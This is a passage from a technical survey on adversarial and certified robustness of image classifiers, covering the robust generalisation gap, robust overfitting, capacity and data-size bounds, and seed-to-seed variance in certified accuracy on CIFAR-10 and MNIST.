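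The pattern also held for corrupted images of familiar classes. A TRADES network gave images the label of their nearest neighbour more often than the standard network did, for all 255 combinations of data set, corruption and strength. On CIFAR-10, this happened 1.35 times as often on average. Images that received the label of their nearest neighbour were more likely to be classified correctly, so this tendency may help when the true class is one the network can choose.

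For an unseen class, every available label is wrong. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to meaning, since an aeroplane's nearest neighbour may be a bird against a similar sky. A nearest-neighbour classifier would score 100% on this measure and still label every input, however far from the training data. Higher agreement makes a network's output on unfamiliar images easier to predict, but it does not show that the network's regions are closed.

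Yang and colleagues tested only standard and empirically robust networks. Leino and colleagues construct a nearest-neighbour classifier to prove that a global certificate can replace local ones, but this doesn't show that trained GloRo Nets behave like one. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested provably robust networks on unseen classes, and the corrupted images in CTBENCH belong to classes the networks were trained on. Such a test would be easy to run on any network that can be retrained without one class, because it needs only predictions, not certificates.

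## From robustness at training points to robustness at new points

Adversarial and certified training both work on the images in the training set, but a network is only useful if it is robust at new images. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on test images. A network can have a very large gap even if every training image has a certificate.

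### How a network can memorise robustness

Suppose a classifier g labels almost every image correctly, but small perturbations easily fool it. We can patch it around the training images:

h(x) = the label of a training image, if x lies within distance ε of that image; otherwise g(x).

If training images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, the patches never conflict, and h is locally robust at every training image. Elsewhere, h is as accurate and as fragile as g. Its robust accuracy is therefore 100% on the training images but little better than g's on new images. Neither adversarial nor certified training rules out such a solution, because both measure the loss only around the training images.

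The patches would protect hardly any new CIFAR-10 images. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between images that the data vary in about 28 independent directions. They calculate that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical new image to be within a Euclidean distance of about 1 from a training image. The usual radius, 0.141, is about a seventh of that distance.

### A task that is easy to learn but not robustly

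Prach and Lampert construct a task on which no learning method can do much better than memorise. Each input consists of d numbers. The first d − 1 are large, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fixed rule φ assigns a class, +1 or −1, to every combination of them. The last number is +δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny, so its sign reveals the class.

- Accuracy is easy. A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the last number is always right.
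- A robust classifier exists. It rounds the large numbers back to +1 or −1 and applies φ, so no perturbation shorter than 1 can change its answer.
- Nobody can learn φ from a small sample. It can be any rule at all, so its value for one combination reveals nothing about the others.

For a training set of n examples, they set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 16 + 7 = 23. The 22 large numbers have 2²² = 4,194,304 combinations, of which the training set contains at most 1.2%. An attack of size δ can set the last number to 0, which leaves only the large numbers to go by. On combinations missing from the training set, any method is then right half the time, averaged over all possible rules. The average robust error is therefore at least

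½ · (1 − 50,000 / 4,194,304) = 49.4%.

A patched classifier shows how misleading robustness at training inputs can be. It looks up the class if the combination occurred in training and otherwise uses the sign of the last number. It classifies every input correctly and is robust up to a radius of 1 at every training input. But at a radius just above δ, it is robust at no more than 1.2% of new inputs, which is far worse than always guessing the same class.

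The classes in this task are well separated, because any two combinations differ by 2 in at least one number. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured on real images therefore doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned from the available data. More data would help, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the dimension. To reach 90% robust accuracy with 22 large numbers, a learner would need to see about 80% of the combinations, which takes around 6.8 million examples, and each additional large number doubles that total.

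Real images are unlikely to be this difficult, because similar photographs often show the same kind of object, whereas φ has no pattern. Prach and Lampert also discuss a milder example, found earlier by Schmidt and colleagues, in which one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

### Storing patches and storing the rule

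Even with unlimited data, a network might be too small to represent a robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the size a ReLU network needs to robustly classify the training set with the size it needs to robustly classify all possible inputs.

A network of modest size can be robust at all n training inputs. If the classes are separated and the radius is less than a quarter of the distance between them, about n·d parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 154 million, the same figure as in Bubeck and Sellke's law. Some data sets provably require at least about √(n·d) parameters, or 12,000 for CIFAR-10, so the true requirement could be much lower than 154 million.

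The argument for new inputs uses a finer version of the same construction. In each input, all numbers but the last lie on a grid, an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each grid point, and the last number is slightly above or below ½ depending on the class. A flat boundary at ½ separates the classes, but a robust network cannot rely on the last number, so it has to reproduce the rule for most of the grid points. A network with a limited number of parameters can produce only a limited number of labellings, so it must fail for some rules.

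If the classes are a distance s apart, the number of parameters must be at least of the order of

(1/s)^((d − 1)/6).

With CIFAR-10's dimension and the smallest ℓ∞ distance that Yang and colleagues found in it, 0.212, this is about 10³⁴⁵. The limit is on what the network can represent, so no learning method or amount of data can overcome it.

The figure applies to the worst possible data in 3,072 dimensions. Li and colleagues also consider data that lie on a curved surface with only k dimensions. The required size then grows exponentially with k instead of d. Their lower limit for this case is of the order of (s·√(d/k))^(−k/2). With k = 28, the estimate by Prach and Lampert, the formula gives less than 1, so it says nothing about CIFAR-10. (Li and colleagues also count only perturbations that stay on the surface. Attacks on images usually change pixels in ways that no real photograph would,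 so the result for surfaces does not cover them.)

Li and colleagues conjecture that present networks have poor robust accuracy on test images because their expressive power is limited, rather than because of the training algorithms. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it is true for photographs. If network size were the main obstacle, more training images alone should bring little improvement.

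### How much more data helps

Prach and Lampert tested this with 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. When they halved the number of images, they doubled the number of passes through them to keep the amount of computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 by about 5 percentage points.

Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, certified accuracy followed an S-shaped curve. It started at chance level, rose steadily with each doubling, and flattened as it approached 100%. More computation on the same images also helped, but much less, and the gains soon levelled off. A fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one when both trained for long enough. This is surprising because convolutional networks are clearly better at ordinary classification.

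Prach and Lampert suggest that the gain per doubling may be steady because the result for a test image depends mainly on its nearest training image. The nth training image has a 1/n chance of becoming the new nearest neighbour, so the expected number of times the nearest neighbour changes grows with log n. The distance to the nearest CIFAR-10 training image shrinks at roughly the rate this explanation predicts.

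At 5 points per doubling, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images. This estimate is probably too optimistic. When Prach and Lampert added as many as a million generated images, certified accuracy kept rising, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. They suspect that the quality of the generated images is part of the reason. Network size probably matters too, since carefully designed networks trained on generated images had already reached 78.1%, and one of them, LipNeXt, has since reached 81.7%.

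Theory offers little reassurance about how much data would be enough. Prach and Lampert prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier eventually becomes robust if it sees enough examples. Their theorem uses the ℓ∞ norm and assumes that a classifier with robustness radius δ exists. The proof goes as follows:

- Since a robust classifier exists, inputs of different classes are at least 2δ apart.
- Divide the input space into boxes with sides of length δ. If a new input shares its box with a training input, the two are at most δ apart and therefore have the same class.
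- After a perturbation smaller than δ/2, the training input in the box is less than 1.5δ away, and every training input of another class is more than 1.5δ away. The nearest neighbour still has the right class.
- With 37 training examples per box on average, at least 99% of new inputs share their box with a training input, however unevenly the data are spread over the boxes.

On CIFAR-10, the measured separation suggests that δ could be about 0.1. This gives ten boxes along each of the 3,072 dimensions, so by the theorem, 37 · 10³⁰⁷² images would be enough to guarantee robustness at a radius just below 0.05. Fewer might be enough, since the bound doesn't account for how little of the space images fill. But even in 28 dimensions, with ten boxes along each, the bound would be 37 · 10²⁸ images.

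### Large and small features in real images

To see whether CIFAR-10 resembles their artificial task, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained a standard network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images that kept only some of the components. Certified accuracy is again for a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

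| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network can reach 85% accuracy with them. A robust network cannot use them because a small perturbation can overwrite them. Robust training mostly fails on the images in the last row, although standard training succeeds. These images come closest to the artificial task because they combine a few large features that generalise badly with many small ones that generalise well.

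The full images resemble the task less closely. Removing all the small components lowers the standard network's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, so it doesn't need them. With the 512 largest components, it still classifies 91% of test images correctly, while the robust network certifies only 61%. Most of the difference between ordinary and robust accuracy must therefore arise within these 512 components. Some of them may still be too small for a robust network to use, but the table doesn't show which.

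Prach and Lampert checked whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the data robustly. They trained two such networks for 3,000 passes, without the usual random changes to the training images and with a loss that rewards very wide margins. The fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual one. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Expressive power therefore does not limit these networks on the current training set, though Prach and Lampert expect much larger training sets to require larger networks.

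The architecture does not prevent ordinary generalisation either. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, multiplying all scores by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't reward wide margins. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on test images but 0.0% certified accuracy. With t = 0.1, small scores increase the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture can generalise well or fit the training images robustly, but no setting they tried gave both high accuracy and high certified accuracy on new images.

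### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

A large gap need not be harmful, since it could arise because robust accuracy improves faster on training images than on test images. In robust overfitting, however, further training lowers robust accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect for adversarial training in 2020.

In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows accuracy on test images under attack, calculated from their error rates.

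| Training | Best during training | At the end | Decline, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 53.2% | 46.1% | 7.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 penalty on weights | 53.6% | 47.0% | 6.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 penalty on weights | 51.4% | 44.8% | 6.6 |
| TRADES | 51.2% | 48.0% | 3.2 |
| Holistic robust training | 52.2% | 50.4% | 1.8 |
| Adversarial, stopped early | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.2 |

Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, hardly helped, but stopping training early avoided almost all of the decline. The loss on attacked test images rose more sharply than the error rate, so the network was assigning increasingly high probability to its wrong answers.

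Bennouna and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about two training sets drawn from the same source. Adversarial training on set A produces network A, along with perturbations that are the most damaging for network A. Training on set B produces a different network and different perturbations. Under certain conditions, the expected gap between test loss and training loss is the sum of two parts:

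- the ordinary overfitting gap of a network trained on images that have already been perturbed, as if the perturbations were fixed
- an "adversary shift", which is the loss of network A on set B when the attack targets network A, minus its loss on set B when the attack targets network B.

The shift cannot be negative, because no perturbation damages network A more than the one chosen to attack it. The shift is large when network A has adapted to the particular perturbations used in its training.

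The theorem requires that the trained network also be the best possible response to the perturbations made against it. This holds for convex losses but not in general for deep networks. Bennouna and colleagues conclude that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training, but the theorem compares adversarial training with ordinary training on perturbed images, which may overfit more or less than training on unaltered images. The theorem doesn't cover certified training.

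Their remedy, holistic robust training, accounts for the possibility that the training set contains too few difficult images. After attacking the images, it gives more weight to those with a high loss, and a parameter r limits how far the weights can move from equal. Suppose half of the attacked images have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0, so the ordinary average is 0.50. With r = 0.1, the difficult half can receive up to 71% of the weight, which raises the training loss to 0.71.

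Among the methods trained to the end, this one lost the least accuracy, but ordinary adversarial training still did better when stopped at the right time (53.1% against 50.4%). Bennouna and colleagues argue that the right time may be hard to find on smaller data sets, because accuracy changes steeply around its peak.

They also call their method "certified", but in a different sense from a certificate for a single input. They prove that, with high probability, the training loss is an upper limit on the average test loss under attack. For n training images, the probability that this limit fails is at most exp(−r·n) times a constant that depends on the set of possible images and labels. This constant may be enormous for photographs. The proof also assumes that training finds the worst perturbation of every image. Projected gradient descent may not find it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the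 loss computed in practice.

Certified training can help against a related problem called catastrophic overfitting. Adversarial training takes less computation with single-step attacks, but the network may suddenly become robust only to the attack used in training, while stronger attacks break it. Unlike in robust overfitting, the network is no longer robust even at the training images. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, found that a suitably tuned certified training method can prevent catastrophic overfitting. In some settings, the resulting networks matched those trained with multi-step attacks. Their finding concerns the choice of attack, not the number of training images, so it does not show that certified training also prevents robust overfitting.

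### Which kind of network has the larger gap

The 1-Lipschitz network in the table of principal components has a certified accuracy of 93% on training images and 62% on test images, a gap of 31 percentage points. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training reached almost 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images. The adversarially trained network of Bennouna and colleagues ended at 46.1% on test images, so if its training accuracy was similarly high, its gap was more than 50 points.

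These two figures don't show that provably robust networks generalise better. The first is for a Euclidean radius of 0.141, while the second is for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which allows much larger changes. A larger radius makes the task harder and could widen the gap for either kind of network.

The 31 points are also a difference between two lower limits, so the true robust gap could be larger or smaller. True robust accuracy is between 93% and 100% on the training images. On test images, it is at least 62% and at most the accuracy on unaltered images. If that accuracy is about 77%, as for the similar network trained with t = 0.1, the true gap is between 16 and 38 points. A small gap is not always a good sign, because a network that does badly on both training and test images also has one.

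Measuring the gap fairly would require using the same attack, norm and radius on both kinds of network, for both training and test images. No such comparison appears to have been published. It would take little computation, because it needs no new training or certificates.

There is better evidence that generalisation limits both kinds of network. Prach and Lampert report that Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for their record network and concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm with current techniques would take far more computation than training a recent large language model.

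In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added one, five or ten million generated images to the training data of four kinds of provably robust network, including GloRo Nets and SortNet. The networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy tended to gain the most certified accuracy. Removing dropout, a common measure against overfitting, also began to help once there were enough images, raising certified accuracy by almost two points, to as much as 41.71%.

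We would expect this if overfitting limits certified accuracy. However, Altstidl and colleagues measured the generalisation gap on unaltered images, so their correlation doesn't show how the robust generalisation gap changes with more data.

### What low sensitivity guarantees about new images

If a network's output changes little around each training image, it should also do well on new images nearby. Xu and Mannor turned this idea into a general bound. Divide all possible labelled images into K cells, so that images in the same cell have the same class and lie close together. If the loss varies by at most s within any cell that contains a training image, the loss at a new image in that cell is within s of the loss at the training image. The training set may also contain too many or too few images from some of the cells. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training images, the average loss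 on new images therefore exceeds the average training loss, with a probability of at least 95%, by no more than

s + √((2K · ln 2 + 2 · ln 20) / n).

A less sensitive network allows larger cells, so K can be smaller for the same s. But for CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, the square root exceeds 1 once there are about 36,000 cells, which makes the bound uninformative. With ten classes, splitting the range of 12 of the 3,072 pixel values in half already gives 40,960 cells. Any usable division would have cells almost as large as the whole image space, and the loss of an accurate classifier can change greatly within such a cell. Even if images vary in only 28 directions, halving the range in each direction gives 268 million combinations.

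Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) use a more refined measure of sensitivity in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*. At a given input, many ReLU units are so far from switching on that they stay off when the input and the weights change slightly, so within that range the network behaves like a smaller one. In a network they trained on MNIST, at most half of the units in each layer were active at any test image. Huang and colleagues used the same observation to tighten certificates, but Muthukumar and Sulam also use it to bound how much the output changes when the weights change.

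Sensitivity to the weights matters because there are infinitely many possible networks. The proof replaces them with a finite list of representatives and shows that a trained network behaves almost like the nearest one on the list. With m labelled training examples, m further unlabelled ones and an attack of Euclidean size ν, the bound has roughly this form:

robust test error ≤ share of attacked training examples with a margin below γ + √(log N / m) + (1 + ν) · S / (γ · m).

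N is the number of representatives and S is the sensitivity of the reduced network. This form omits constants and logarithmic factors. The size of the attack appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/m. In earlier bounds, the corresponding term shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m.

The middle term makes the bound uninformative for most networks, because log N grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Muthukumar and Sulam's certificate experiments include a network with two hidden layers of 500 units and about 647,000 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images. For this network, the middle term is about √(647,000 / 55,000) = 3.4, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 65 million images. Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when a network has many more parameters than training examples, and they attribute this to the proof technique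 rather than to their measure of sensitivity.

Experiments don't suggest that low sensitivity is enough either. Even the smoothest networks of Yang and colleagues had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks to overfit. These networks have a low global Lipschitz constant and wide margins at the training images, but they still do badly on test images.

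A test set gives a far more useful guarantee than either bound. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 random test images, its certified accuracy on all images from the same source lies within 1.4 percentage points of that, with 95% confidence. This follows from standard sampling theory and holds for a network of any size, provided nobody used the test images to choose it. Researchers have been comparing methods on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, so published results may be somewhat too optimistic.

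### Certificates for images not yet seen

A certificate for one image doesn't apply to any other. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, show how much accuracy and certificates on known data can leave open. They prove several results for networks with two classes and data whose classes are separated:

- For some data distributions, there is a network that classifies all training and test inputs correctly but is unstable at almost half of them. With 60,000 inputs in total, the share is at least 49%, except with a probability of less than one in 100,000. At these inputs, nearly every tiny random perturbation changes the prediction.
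- Another network with the same architecture also makes no errors and is robust at all of these inputs. Its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network.
- For other distributions, the robust network is very likely to be robust at every training and test input, yet it has a small probability p of being unstable at a future one.

The unstable network in the first result fails because the data lie exactly on its decision boundary. The usual loss depends only on whether the labels are correct, so it cannot distinguish this network from the robust one. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't help, because rescaling the scores doesn't move the boundary. Certificates would reveal the problem, because the margin and the certified radius are both zero on the boundary.

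The third result is harder to detect. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a certificate is not guaranteed to remain valid for future samples, and that one would have to certify the network on a number of inputs that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is right if the aim is to rule out every possible failure. If one future input in 10,000 were unstable, a test set of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no unstable inputs.

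But a test set can still put an upper limit on how common such failures are likely to be. If all of 10,000 random test inputs have certificates, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of future inputs from the same source will lack one. In the construction by Bastounis and colleagues, p is proportional to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of values in an input, so failures become exponentially rarer as n grows and finding one takes exponentially more data.

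A provably robust network can also compute a new certificate for each image as it arrives, as a GloRo Net does automatically. An unstable prediction would then show up as a missing certificate, a check that adversarially trained networks lack.

### Differences between training runs

Certified accuracy can also depend on chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, and ten more to recognise frost in satellite images of Mars. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for the Mars images. They then ran a leading verifier for up to five minutes per image to try to certify each network's ℓ∞ robustness on the first 100 test images.

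The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the number of certified images across the ten networks, for some of the radii. The last column gives the correlation between the results on the first 50 images and on the other 50. A high value means a network which does well on one half also does well on the other.

| Data and radius | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
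| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 98.9% |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 73.3% |

The differences are striking because the networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation in ordinary accuracy of only 0.057 percentage points on MNIST. The high correlations show that some MNIST networks really are easier to certify than others.

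The spread exaggerates how much the networks differ, though. The mean number of certified images falls from 81.6 at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3 at 0.008, or about 30 images for every 0.001. A network whose certified radii are 0.001 larger than average would have about 30 more certified images at 0.007, so the standard deviation of 28.9 could come from differences in radius of only about 14%.

On the Mars images, the small test set may account for much of the spread. If ten equally robust networks were tested on 100 images, each failing independently, and roughly half of the images had certificates, the number certified would have a standard deviation of about 5. Le and Cao found a standard deviation between 5 and 6 at most of the radii they tested. The weak correlations between the two halves fit this explanation. At a radius of 0.0009, both the spread and the correlation are higher, so real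 differences between the networks probably matter more there.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The largest improvement in those papers is 9.85 percentage points, which is less than the largest standard deviation on either of Le and Cao's data sets. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because they trained their networks in the ordinary way, without attacks or bounds, while the papers concern methods designed to produce robust networks. The radii are also much smaller than the 0.1 or 0.3 common for provably robust networks on MNIST. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, three training runs with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but they don't suggest one of 10 or 30 points.

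Their advice to report uncertainty is still sound for smaller improvements. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.37 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.52. The 0.67-point lead of Melis and colleagues' student network over MTL-IBP could therefore easily be due to chance.
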